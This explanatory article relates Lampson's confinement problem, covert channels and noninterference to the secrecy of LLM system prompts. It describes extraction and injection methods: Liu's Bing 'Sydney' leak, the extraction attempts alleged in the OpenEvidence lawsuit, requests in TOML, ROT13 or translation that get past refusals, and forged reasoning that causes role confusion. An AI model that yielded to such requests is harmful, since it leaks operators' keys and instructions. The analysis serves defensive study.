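# Lampson's confinement problem and the secrecy of system prompts

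## System prompts and why operators try to keep them secret

A system prompt is text that an operator, the company or person deploying a language model, places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. A bank that builds a customer assistant on a general-purpose model might instruct it to answer questions about accounts, never give investment advice, and look up balances with a particular tool. Users, the people who type questions to the assistant, do not normally see the system prompt, and many operators include an instruction in it to keep it secret.

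Such orders often fail. Extraction is security researchers' term for getting a model to disclose its system prompt or a secret inside it, and outsiders have done this with many products. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub of system prompts extracted from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than thirty other AI products. Some models give up the text when a user asks for it. Others refuse the plain request but then supply the text in translation, in encoded form or as a data file. Computer scientists faced the general problem long before language models existed. In 1973 Butler Lampson published a short note on how to run a program that handles confidential information without letting the program pass it on.

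### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, represented as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating these steps to produce a reply. Before each reply, the software builds one sequence from the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of any tools (programs the model can call, such as a search engine or a database).

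OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), a court filing discussed further below, contains a simple example of this joining. A shop uses its system prompt to request the status of the order number that follows. The user types "Order No. 555", and the model receives both pieces as a single instruction. If the user types a new instruction instead of an order number, the model receives that instruction in the same sequence. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider writes text that diverts the model from the operator's task.

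Role labels give chat models some protection by marking where each system message, user message and tool output begins. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes the model's input as a time-ordered list of messages ranked by privilege, with the system prompt highest, followed by the user, the conversation history and tool results. Under this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, the model should follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. If a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation and the model then opens an email that asks for them, it should follow the system prompt.

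The labels, however, are conventions that models learn, and no mechanism enforces them. An operating system can stop one program from reading another's memory because the processor checks every access and blocks forbidden ones. No such check separates a system prompt's tokens from those of a user's message. Developers instead train the model to respect the ranking, typically through what *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes as dedicated alignment training. They also fix the role labels during that training, so models learn a small set of ranks, fewer than five according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026). Wallace and colleagues, who formalised the hierarchy in 2024, showed that such training makes models more robust, but Serpa and colleagues point out that a learned property can still fail under attacks the training did not anticipate.

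Models can mistake untrusted text for trusted text, partly because they infer a text's role from its style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. They found that the model represented injected text that imitated a trusted role in much the same way as genuine text from that role, regardless of its label. They also planted forged reasoning, written to resemble the model's own, in user prompts and tool outputs. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, on tasks where the baseline was close to zero. The measured degree of role confusion predicted success before the model had produced any tokens.

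Even a model that ranked every instruction correctly would still have the system prompt in its input, because the prompt can influence a reply only if its tokens are in the sequence from which the model computes that reply. The component that writes answers to the user therefore always holds the secret. Other software can often avoid this. A login page, for example, can check a password against a stored scrambled version without storing the password itself, but a model cannot follow scrambled instructions that it is unable to read. OpenEvidence listed encrypted code among its safeguards. Encryption protects a file from someone who breaks into the server, but the text that reaches the model has to be usable.

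### What operators write, and whom they want to keep out

Most system prompts contain a persona, a set of policies and descriptions of tools. The persona fixes the assistant's name, tone and field of expertise. The policies set out which subjects it should decline and how it should handle awkward requests. The tool descriptions list the programs the model can call and how to call them, and in products that act on a user's behalf they can reveal much of the system's design. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) adds that some deployments include hidden defensive instructions or secret tokens meant to reveal a prompt injection. Some operators also include database passwords and keys for other companies' services, against the explicit advice of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP),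 a nonprofit that publishes security guidance.

The case for secrecy is clearest for keys. Anyone who reads a valid key can use it, and the operator's only remedy is to cancel it. The case for keeping policies secret is weaker but still real. Sahu and colleagues describe an extracted system prompt as reconnaissance, because an attacker can learn from it what the assistant can do and what defences it has, and can use even a fragment to aim the next attempt. An attacker who knows the exact wording of a rule can look for requests it doesn't cover.

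The third reason is competition, though most of the evidence for it comes from companies with a stake in the question. OpenEvidence told the court that operators write their system prompts after studying market needs, user behaviour and gaps in rivals' products, and that only a handful of its own employees are allowed to see its prompts. Some developers disagree and publish their system prompts.

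The best-known early leak exposed the rules for a chatbot that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Within days, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, asked the chatbot what was at the beginning of the document above, and then asked for the sentences that followed. Its replies revealed the system prompt, which gave the chatbot the code name Sydney and ordered it not to disclose that name. Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine. Liu's question closely matched how the chatbot works, since a system prompt is the beginning of the document that the model continues.

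Bing's weakness was common at the time. Serpa and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which researchers attacked 36 commercial applications, including the note-taking service Notion, and found 31 of them vulnerable. The consequences included theft of the applications' system prompts, and ten vendors confirmed the faults.

### The OpenEvidence lawsuit

Two years after the Bing leak, OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions, asked a court to treat attempted extraction of its system prompt as theft. On 26 February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's chief medical officer in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that the officer had registered with another clinician's identification number and sent dozens of messages meant to obtain the prompt. Several of these attached the request to an ordinary question about a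 drug. One was a request for the instructions the chatbot had received, in French and in language suitable for patients.

Pathway Medical responded in June with its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), which described the matter as a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot had replied, with variations, that the question was outside its scope. The memorandum argued that OpenEvidence had alleged only attempts to obtain its system prompt and had never identified, even under seal, what in the prompt was secret. OpenEvidence's position on the first point was weak. It conceded that the full extent of what Pathway had obtained was unclear, and it alleged only "on information and belief" that this included some or all of the system prompt.

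The harder legal issue was whether a system prompt can be a trade secret when the public can question the product that contains it. Under the US statute, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. If a few typed questions can extract a system prompt, a rival can argue that anyone could readily have found it out and that telling the model to keep it secret was never a reasonable measure. An operator can reply that tricking a chatbot is not a proper means.

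OpenEvidence had also accused Pathway of circumventing a technical protection on a copyrighted work. In response, Pathway cited a 2024 recommendation from the US Copyright Office, which Pathway said found adversarial prompts technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Whether or not this argument holds in copyright law, it describes the engineering problem accurately. A user asks for the system prompt in typed text, like any other question, and if the model complies, it discloses the secret in an ordinary reply.

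No court resolved the trade-secret issue in this dispute. Doximity, an American network for medical professionals that OpenEvidence had sued separately in June 2025, bought Pathway that summer. In October OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit without prejudice, which left it free to sue again, and said it would pursue the allegations in the Doximity case, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Six days later OpenEvidence added Pathway as a defendant in that case and dropped the trade-secret claim, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Doximity's annual report. In January 2026 the judge let the claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment proceed. The court paused the case for mediation on 30 June, according to Doximity's next quarterly report (2026), and by 20 October the two companies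 had settled, as Hughes reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026). Before the settlement, Gershenson and Pope (2026) had written in *Trade Secrets 2026* that the Pathway suit raised the important questions and left them unanswered.

### A refusal, and then a TOML file

OpenEvidence had also trained its model to resist such requests, and according to Pathway the model did resist them. Refusal is the usual defence, and Sahu and colleagues tested how well it works. In their example, the system prompt gives the model a key, "violet-orbit-grapes-7421", and tells it not to reveal, repeat or refer to the key in any form. The models refuse when a user asks directly for the key or the instructions, but several of them print the system instruction in whole or in part when the user asks for it in TOML format. Requests for the instruction in a specific format often succeeded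 in these experiments, though success rates varied widely between formats.

TOML is a plain-text format that programmers use for configuration files. It stores information as names with values, so the secret might appear in a reply as the line `key = "violet-orbit-grapes-7421"`. This line reveals as much as the plain version because it contains every character of the key. Writing content in a structured data format like this is called serialisation, and YAML and JSON are other common formats for it.

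Sahu and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to recognise forbidden requests by their surface features, and that a request to reformat text looks like routine office work. That would explain the pattern, but their experiment measures only whether the text leaks, not what happens inside the model.

Serialisation is one kind of encoding, which is any rule for turning a text into another form from which someone can recover it. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, so "violet" becomes "ivbyrg". Morse code and Base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 printable characters, are also encodings. A good translation comes close to being one, since a reader can recover the meaning if not the exact words. If an operator uses a program to search replies for the key, the program would find it in the TOML file but miss it in the ROT13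 version.

The operator can also restrict the model's output format, which is the set of replies it is allowed to give. An ordinary chatbot has the widest format, free text, which includes every TOML file and every ROT13 string. A narrower format might allow only replies below a certain length, a choice from a fixed menu, or a single yes or no. A yes-or-no format rules out TOML and ROT13, but a user could still ask whether the key begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet, and a truthful "no" would eliminate half the possibilities.

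Each restriction on the model's output also makes the model less useful. A medical chatbot that can only say yes or no, for example, is of little use to a doctor. Operators would like to know whether any output format lets the model do its job without revealing the system prompt to the user. Lampson asked much the same question about programs that had to send their owners a bill.

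## Lampson's confinement problem and the kinds of channel

The confinement problem dates from a time when many people shared one large computer and ran each other's programs on it. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes three parties: a customer with confidential data, a service, which is a program the customer runs on that data, and the service's owner, who is entitled to payment but not to the data. Suppose a company runs a borrowed payroll program on its staff records. The program has to read the salaries to do its work, but the company wants to be sure that the program's owner never sees them.

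Access controls solve only part of this problem. They can keep the payroll program away from the company's other files, but not from the salaries, because it needs them. Lampson saw two ways the service could still harm the customer. It might do its job badly, but the customer could then claim compensation, with the wrong results as evidence. Or it might leak the customer's data to the service's owner, and the customer would generally have no sign of it. The confinement problem is how to constrain a program so that it cannot leak.

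Lampson wanted a solution that would confine any program, including one written to leak. The solution did not have to keep the program working, and a misbehaving program might well get stuck while trying to escape. The system imposes confinement while a program runs, so the same payroll program could run confined for one customer and unconfined for another.

### Seven ways to leak

Lampson listed seven possible leaks, numbered 0 to 6. The first four are fairly plain:

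- **0.** The service remembers the data and returns it when its owner next calls it.
- **1.** The service writes the data to a permanent file in its owner's directory.
- **2.** The service creates a temporary file and gives its owner access. The owner checks for the file often enough to read it before the service finishes and the file disappears.
- **3.** The service sends a message to a program that its owner controls.

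Leak 4 is the bill. The service's owner has to receive a copy, so a service that sets the amount can hide data in it. If the charge can be any of 1,024 amounts, it can carry ten bits, enough to single out one employee among a thousand. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. The service can also encode data in the amount of computer time it uses, if its owner pays for that time. Making the customer pay instead removes this version of the leak.

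Leak 5 uses file locks, and the service does not have to write anything. Some systems prevent programs from reading and writing a file at the same time. If the service is reading a file, its owner's program gets an error when it tries to open the same file for writing. The error reveals one bit, namely that the service has the file open. Lampson showed how to build a steady stream of bits from this, using three files called `data`, `sendclock` and `receiveclock`:

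1. The service opens `data` to send a 1, or leaves it closed to send a 0. It then opens `sendclock` to show that the bit is ready.
2. The owner's program, which has been testing `sendclock` repeatedly, finds it open. It tries to open `data` and records a 1 if it gets an error or a 0 if it succeeds. It then opens `receiveclock` as an acknowledgement.
3. The service finds `receiveclock` open and closes `sendclock`.
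4. The owner's program finds `sendclock` closed and closes `receiveclock`. The service can now send the next bit.

Without the two clock files, the owner's program could not tell two 1s in a row from a single 1 read twice. A letter in an eight-bit code takes eight rounds. The service needs only permission to read files that its owner can write, so a rule against writing to the owner's files would not stop it.

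Leak 6 is the service's effect on the rest of the system. The service can switch between heavy computing and heavy use of the disk, or change how often it moves pages of memory to and from the disk. A program that the service's owner runs at the same time can observe the changes in the computer's performance. Other programs disturb this signal, but Lampson pointed out that information theory provides encodings that get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero. This reliability makes transmission slower. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) gives the example of a channel that delivers one bit about every seventeen minutes, with a quarter of the bits wrong. A spy who received the same yes-or-no answer repeatedly would still reach 99% confidence in around five hours.

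### Lampson's rules

Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning it keeps no information from one call to the next. This rule closes leak 0 and was easy to enforce in most programming systems of the time.

Total isolation would prevent the other leaks. A totally isolated program makes no calls on any other program, and a call includes any transfer of control that the program causes. But almost no useful program could run this way. Even opening a file is a call on the supervisor, the central part of the operating system, and the file-lock example shows that a call that seems harmless can leak information. The system-load example shows that a program can also leak information through calls it never makes explicitly, such as those that move its memory to and from the disk.

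Lampson therefore relaxed the rule. Under the new version, which he called transitivity, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. If the payroll program uses a sorting program, for instance, the company must either trust the sorting program not to leak or confine it as well. The supervisor cannot run confined, so the customer has to trust it, and the supervisor has to guard against every possible leak.

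Lampson argued that a supervisor could do this by enumerating all the channels and blocking each one. Their number was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". This is a reasonable view of an operating system, because its designers fix its operations and the values it stores before any borrowed program runs. But Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He considered his own examples enough for a plausibility argument because they covered the full range he had been able to think of.

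Lampson's claim was about the channels themselves. A service and its owner can agree on any code for sending information through a bill or a file lock, so nobody could list them all in advance. A defence therefore has to control what enters the channel, whatever code the two parties use.

Lampson sorted the channels in his examples into three classes:

- **Storage channels** use storage that the supervisor maintains. The service can write to it, and an unconfined program can read it, either soon afterwards or later.
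- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the confined service uses properly, such as the bill.
- **Covert channels** are "not intended for information transfer at all". Lampson's example was the service's effect on the system load.

All the leaks except the bill and the system load are storage channels in this scheme. The file lock is one because the supervisor stores the fact that a file is open, even though nobody intended that fact to carry a message. Lampson thought that supervisors could block storage channels with fairly straightforward techniques. To stop the file-lock leak, for example, the supervisor can copy the file when someone else tries to write to it. The service keeps reading the copy, and the writer can't tell that anyone was reading. The main difficulty was finding every kind of storage that the supervisor provides.

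For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, under which the customer determines everything that the confined program puts into them. He admitted that letting customers determine their own bills seemed absurd at first, but compared it to an industrial purchase order. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the charge, and the vendor can accept or reject the order. A trusted intermediary could do the calculation automatically. Because the service no longer chooses the amount, it cannot encode data in the bill. Its right to reject the call might still leave a small leak, which Lampson did not discuss, if it could read the data before deciding and its owner could learn of the refusal.

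Masking a covert channel takes more work, because a customer cannot simply write down a program's effect on the system load. Under Lampson's enforcement rule, the supervisor must make that effect match the customer's specification, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. He called this conceptually straightforward but possibly demanding. If the customer would accept some leakage, a less demanding alternative was to limit the capacity of the covert channels, the largest number of bits they could reliably carry.

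### Storage looked easy and time looked hard

Two years later, in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, examined what it would take to close each class of channel. For storage channels, he proposed proving that an operating system stops borrowed programs from writing information where a formal security policy forbids it. One such policy was the *-property (star property), which *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013) summarises as "no write down". A program working at the secret level can write only to files marked secret or higher. If the company marks its salaries secret, the payroll program can write only to files that its owner cannot read without clearance.

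Lipner connected the covert channels to how a program and its author perceive time. Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* outline his remedy, which was to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. If the payroll program slowed the computer down, another program's clock would not register the delay. But the owner could still compare the program's progress with a wristwatch. Lipner concluded that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, while closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". He thought it might even be impossible where programs share physical resources.

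These losses were in computing efficiency. Closing the legitimate channel did little harm to the service in Lampson's example because the output was a bill. The customer can calculate a bill from published prices, and the service can still do its main job when someone else sets the amount.

Lipner had written that either the *-property or another rule, the high-water mark, could solve the problem for storage channels. The high-water mark gives every new file the classification of the most highly classified file that its creator has read. In October 1975, before Lipner had presented his paper, *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Saltzer, 1975) showed that this rule could itself open a channel. If other programs can detect that a file exists, even when they cannot read it, a confined program can send a ten-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 files for a less highly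 classified program to count. Saltzer thought that the *-property avoided this problem and suggested renaming that rule the confinement property.

Jonathan Millen, who worked on a secure operating system at MITRE, had a similar surprise, which he recalled in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999). He had just proved mathematically that the system satisfied the security model containing the *-property when he heard its designer explain how a highly classified process could signal to a less classified one by using up the disk quota. The proof covered files and the rules for reading and writing them. One program could also change the amount of free disk space and another could observe it, but the model did not treat free space as a place to put data.

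### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

The disk quota shows why Lampson's call to enumerate every channel needed a method. Kemmerer proposed one in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* in 1983, and also changed the terminology. He called a channel overt if it uses something people normally regard as a container for data, such as a file, a buffer or an input/output device. Covert channels use other things, such as file locks, device-busy flags or the passing of time. He divided covert channels into storage and timing channels, and said in a footnote that his definition differed from Lampson's.

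In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored value or state that the receiver can observe. In a timing channel, the receiver gets information from when something happens or how long it takes. Kemmerer gave four minimum conditions for each.

| | Storage channel | Timing channel |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Sender and receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource. | Sender and receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource. |
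| (b) | The sender can force the attribute to change. | Sender and receiver have access to a time reference, such as a real-time clock. |
| (c) | The receiver can detect the change. | The sender can alter how long the receiver takes to detect a change in the attribute. |
| (d) | Some mechanism starts the communication and keeps the events in order. | Some mechanism starts the processes and keeps the events in order. |

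An attribute is one property of a resource, such as a file's size or whether it is locked. Kemmerer treated attributes separately because two programs may be able to read different properties of the same file. A shared processor's response time is also an attribute, and it can carry a message. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, describes a simple timing channel that works this way between two programs. At each of a series of prearranged moments, the sender runs to signal a 1 or stays idle to signal a 0. The receiver can detect which because it cannot use the processor while the sender is running.

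To look for channels, an analyst draws a table with the attributes of every shared resource as rows and the system's operations as columns. Each cell contains an R if the operation refers to the attribute, an M if it modifies it, or both. Kemmerer's example was a small file system in which a program must lock a file before writing to it and open a file before reading it. The in-use set lists the programs that currently have the file open for reading. Part of his matrix looks like this:

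| Attribute of a file | Write | Read | Lock | Open | Ask if locked | Ask if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (its contents) | M | R | | | | |
| Locked | R | | R, M | R | R | |
| In-use set | | R | R | R, M | | R |

A row with an M in one column and an R in another may be a channel. The value row represents ordinary data passing through a file, which access controls have to govern. The in-use set row corresponds to Lampson's file-lock leak. The service opens a file for reading, which modifies the set, and an owner with write permission for the file checks whether anyone has it open.

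Operations can also reveal attributes indirectly. Suppose logging in refers to the password file and updates a record of who is active. A second operation that refers to that record might reveal something about the password file without ever touching it. Kemmerer therefore had the analyst add indirect references to the table until no new ones appeared.

Using the matrix, the analyst can easily discard attributes that fail any of the first three conditions for a storage channel. For the fourth, the analyst has to devise a scenario in which the two programs communicate, and Kemmerer admitted that this takes imagination and insight into the system. He said the method increased confidence that the analyst had found every channel but did not guarantee it. After finding a channel, the analyst estimates how many bits per second it can carry and decides whether to block it, add noise or ignore it.

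Kemmerer also considered a channel worth worrying about only if the sender and receiver were in separate protection domains and the system forbade them to communicate directly.

### How "covert channel" changed its meaning

Several authors moved away from Lampson's definition before Kemmerer did, according to Gligor's guide, published by the US National Computer Security Center. In 1977 Schaefer and colleagues defined covert channels by the use of variables that describe the state of resources, which would include a file lock. By the 1980s many researchers used the term for channels that Lampson had classed as storage.

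The US Defense Department made the newer terms official in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book. It first appeared in August 1983 and became a department standard in December 1985. The Orange Book defined a covert channel as one that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy, and divided such channels into storage and timing channels. Developers had to search for storage channels to earn one of its higher ratings, and for timing channels as well to earn the next rating up.

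This definition made the security policy central, and Gligor concluded from it that covert-channel analysis makes sense only when the system enforces a mandatory policy on information flow. A discretionary policy leaves access to each user's choice, so the system cannot determine whether a program acting for a user is releasing that user's information legitimately. Gligor argued that if the program can already release the information through ordinary requests, it is not meaningful to ask how it might do so through a covert channel.

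The Orange Book also adopted a version of Lampson's fallback by tolerating covert channels that were slow enough. Proctor and Neumann objected that a security officer should care mainly about whether data leaks, not how fast. They accepted slow channels in special cases, such as when tactical information would no longer need to be secret by the time it leaked. Otherwise they wanted systems with no covert channels at all, which they thought designers could build by using separate processors for different levels of secrecy.

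In a paper first presented in 1991, Wray (1992) also questioned the distinction between storage and timing channels, arguing that some channels have features of both. Millen gives the example of the disk-arm channel, which Wray described as a timing channel with a storage exploitation. A disk's arm stays where the last request sent it, so one program can leave it in a chosen position. Another program then makes two requests and infers the arm's position from which request finishes first. The position is a stored state, but the receiver learns it from the order of events. Wray proposed a new model of timing channels that covers such cases and argued that his method and Kemmerer's could together find all the channels in a system.

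Gligor went further and wrote that, in theory, there was no fundamental distinction between the two types. He kept the terms only for consistency with the Orange Book. By his account, a storage channel becomes a timing channel if the programs coordinate by a clock instead of by stored signals. For example, if the service and its owner's program in Lampson's file-lock leak dropped the two clock files and agreed to exchange a bit every second, the same lock would carry the same data, but the channel would now count as a timing channel.

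Lampson's legitimate channels had no obvious place in this scheme. A service has permission to send its owner a bill, so the bill falls outside the channels that concerned Kemmerer. Millen wrote that researchers now treated legitimate channels as examples of information hiding. Two processes that use a covert channel have no permission to communicate, whereas in information hiding the two parties may communicate, but a censor restricts what they can say, so they conceal forbidden content inside permitted content. Millen's standard example is a picture in which the sender replaces the two least significant bits of each pixel with a secret message, a change that no one would notice. In a cryptographic version he also mentioned, the sender signals one bit by choosing which of two keys to use to sign a permitted message.

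Usage still varies. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* teaches Lampson's three classes and describes legitimate channels as declared outputs, but it lists locks under covert channels, which Lampson did not do. The following classification applies Kemmerer's and Millen's terms to Lampson's seven leaks.

| Lampson's leak | Lampson's class | Later term |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The service's own memory | Storage | Overt channel |
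| 1. Permanent file | Storage | Overt channel |
| 2. Temporary file | Storage | Overt channel |
| 3. Message to the owner's program | Storage | Overt channel |
| 4. Bill | Legitimate | Information hiding |
| 5. File lock | Storage | Covert storage channel |
| 6. System load | Covert | Covert timing channel |

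## What it would mean to confine a system prompt

In Lampson's payroll example, the company that calls the program can see everything it prints, because the salaries belong to the company. A system prompt reverses this arrangement, because the operator wants to keep its text from the user, who calls the model by sending it a message.

Lampson knew about the reverse problem, in which a service needs protection from its customer because it is a proprietary program or has private data of its own. He mentioned it alongside other practical matters, such as error handling, and set them all aside: "These things, while interesting, will not concern us here."

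Because of the reversal, even total isolation, Lampson's strictest rule, would not keep a system prompt secret. A model with no tools, no memory of earlier conversations and no connection to any other program would satisfy the rule and could still print its system prompt for the user. Masking would also be the job of a different party. Lampson let the caller determine what went into each channel because the caller owned the secret. The operator owns the system prompt, so the operator would have to determine the content of the replies, but operators use language models because they can't write every reply in advance.

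Some prompt injections fit Lampson's roles. Suppose a user's assistant reads an email containing an outsider's instruction to forward private documents. If the model obeys, a program that the user called has leaked the user's data to a third party. Lampson's approach carries over fairly directly. The software around the model can block anything sent to an address the user has not approved, and the user still gets a complete answer. An operator cannot protect a system prompt this way, because the user is the one who must not see the prompt, and the reply goes to the user.

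| | Lampson's payroll program | Secret system prompt | Text planted in an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Salaries | The operator's instructions | The user's documents |
| Owner of the secret | The company | The operator | The user |
| Program that handles it | The payroll program | The model | The model |
| Caller | The company | The user | The user |
| Forbidden receiver | The program's owner | The user | The outsider |

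### A deputy with two masters

Lampson's rules also had to confine a program deliberately written to leak, whereas a chatbot usually leaks its system prompt because a user has misdirected it.

In an older example from computer security, an outsider used a legitimate program to harm its owner. Hardy told this "nearly true" story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there, but the same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler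 did, and it overwrote the bills.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler "serves two masters", and it had some authority from each but no way to keep the two apart. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose whose authority to use, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so could not give the compiler one.

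A bank's chatbot also acts for both the operator, who supplies its system prompt, and the user, who asks it to format, translate or summarise text. When a user asks for the instructions as a data file, the model performs the user's task on the operator's text. Capabilities solved Hardy's problem because the compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate steps, and each step could have its own permission. A model computes every token from the whole sequence, so no step uses only the text the user is entitled to see.

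The comparison is imperfect because Hardy's compiler destroyed data, whereas a chatbot discloses it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* formally defines when a program is free of such attacks and relates the definition to integrity, which concerns the influence of untrusted input on trusted data. Extracting a system prompt involves a failure of integrity, when the user's text changes what the model does, followed by a failure of secrecy, when the reply contains the operator's text.

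Any defence that could confine a malicious program would also confine a confused one, so Lampson's standard is strict enough for system prompts. It may be stricter than necessary. A malicious service and its owner can agree on a secret code beforehand, but a user who wants a misdirected model to use one normally has to explain it in the conversation, where the operator can read it.

### Noninterference

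To say whether a system prompt is confined, an operator needs to define what the user must not learn. The strictest candidate is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for groups of users who share a system. Group *G* does not interfere with group *H* if nothing the members of *G* do affects what the members of *H* see.

Their formal version treats the system as a machine with an internal state. Users give it commands, which change the state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let *w* ∖ *G* be the same sequence without the commands that came from *G*. Write view(*w*, *u*) for what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w*. Then *G* does not interfere with *H* if

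> view(*w*, *u*) = view(*w* ∖ *G*, *u*) for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*.

If the members of *G* create and delete files, for example, the members of *H* must see exactly what they would have seen if *G* had done nothing. Because the definition covers every route from *G* to *H*, it removes the need in Lampson's approach to list the channels first.

For a chatbot, *G* is the operator, whose one command is to set the system prompt, and *H* is the user. Software usually picks a model's tokens partly at random, so the natural adaptation compares probabilities instead of single replies:

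> Pr(*r* | *p*, *x*) = Pr(*r* | *q*, *x*) for all system prompts *p* and *q*, all user messages *x* and all replies *r*.

No useful system prompt can meet this condition, because if a prompt met it, the operator could delete the prompt without anyone noticing. If a bank's system prompt forbids investment advice, for example, the assistant declines a question about shares that it would otherwise have answered, and the user can see the difference.

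In Goguen and Meseguer's framework, a security policy is a set of noninterference requirements, and a designer can allow exceptions by attaching conditions to each one, for instance to let someone declassify a document. But they explicitly left out the danger that people might infer forbidden information, by logic or statistics, from information they are allowed to have. That danger is central here because a chatbot's user is allowed to have every ordinary reply, and the system prompt has influenced all of them.

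### Deciding what may be released

Many useful programs fail strict noninterference. A program that publishes the average salary reveals something about individual salaries, and a login page that rejects a wrong password reveals that the password is something else. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands surveyed policies that let such programs declassify, or deliberately release, some secret information. They sorted the policies by what a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when.

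One way to specify what a program may release is to sort the possible secrets into classes and require the program to give the same output for any two secrets in the same class. An observer can then learn which class the secret belongs to and nothing more. For example, if a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even, there are two classes, and 4 and 10 must produce the same output. The rule is noninterference again if all secrets are in a single class, and it lets the program reveal everything if each secret has its own class.

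An operator could put two system prompts in the same class if they differ only in a key. The replies could then depend on the persona, the policies and the tools, but not on the key. The operator could instead put all paraphrases of the same instructions in one class, which would protect the wording but let the replies reveal the meaning.

By the same reasoning, an operator could at most hope to hide which of several equivalent system prompts the model was given, where two prompts are equivalent if the model would respond identically under both in every possible conversation. Someone who could ask unlimited questions could always identify the class of equivalent prompts, because the class is a description of how the assistant behaves. A policy that hid more would force the model to behave identically under system prompts meant to make it behave differently.

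Sabelfeld and Sands point out that, under such a policy, permission to release a value is equivalent to permission to release any reversible transformation of it, because both releases group the secrets into the same classes. A policy that lets a model print its system prompt in ROT13 therefore also lets it print the prompt in plain text.

Specifying what a program may release does not protect a secret if an attacker can choose which part is released. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may reveal four digits of a credit card number with each purchase, for its records. If the policy does not say who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number. Chatbot users have similar control because they choose every question.

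Zdancewic and Myers proposed a standard for this problem, robust declassification, under which an attacker who manipulates the system must learn no more than one who only watches it. Applied loosely to chatbots, it would mean that a user who crafts extraction requests learns no more about the system prompt than a user who asks ordinary questions. This is a more realistic goal than noninterference because it allows the assistant's behaviour to reveal something. The protection it offers depends on how much the ordinary answers reveal.

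### Wording, content and single facts

An operator may want to protect the exact wording of a system prompt, its content, or individual facts in it, and a reply can disclose one of these without the others.

The wording of a system prompt matters to an operator who has spent months testing phrasings and does not want a rival to copy the result. The wording leaks when the model prints the text or a reversible encoding of it. In principle, an assistant can follow the prompt without revealing which of many equivalent phrasings the operator used.

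Content is what the instructions mean, so a paraphrase or translation discloses it. It is the hardest of these to keep secret because the model is supposed to act on it, and even a refusal can reveal a policy. Some rules may still stay hidden for a long time because few users ever bring about the situations they cover.

A single fact might be a key, a code name such as Sydney, or the largest refund an assistant may approve. Whether replies can be independent of such a fact depends on how the model uses it. The bank's answers about opening hours should be the same whatever the key is, but an assistant that approves refunds up to £200 has to behave differently from one with a £100 limit.

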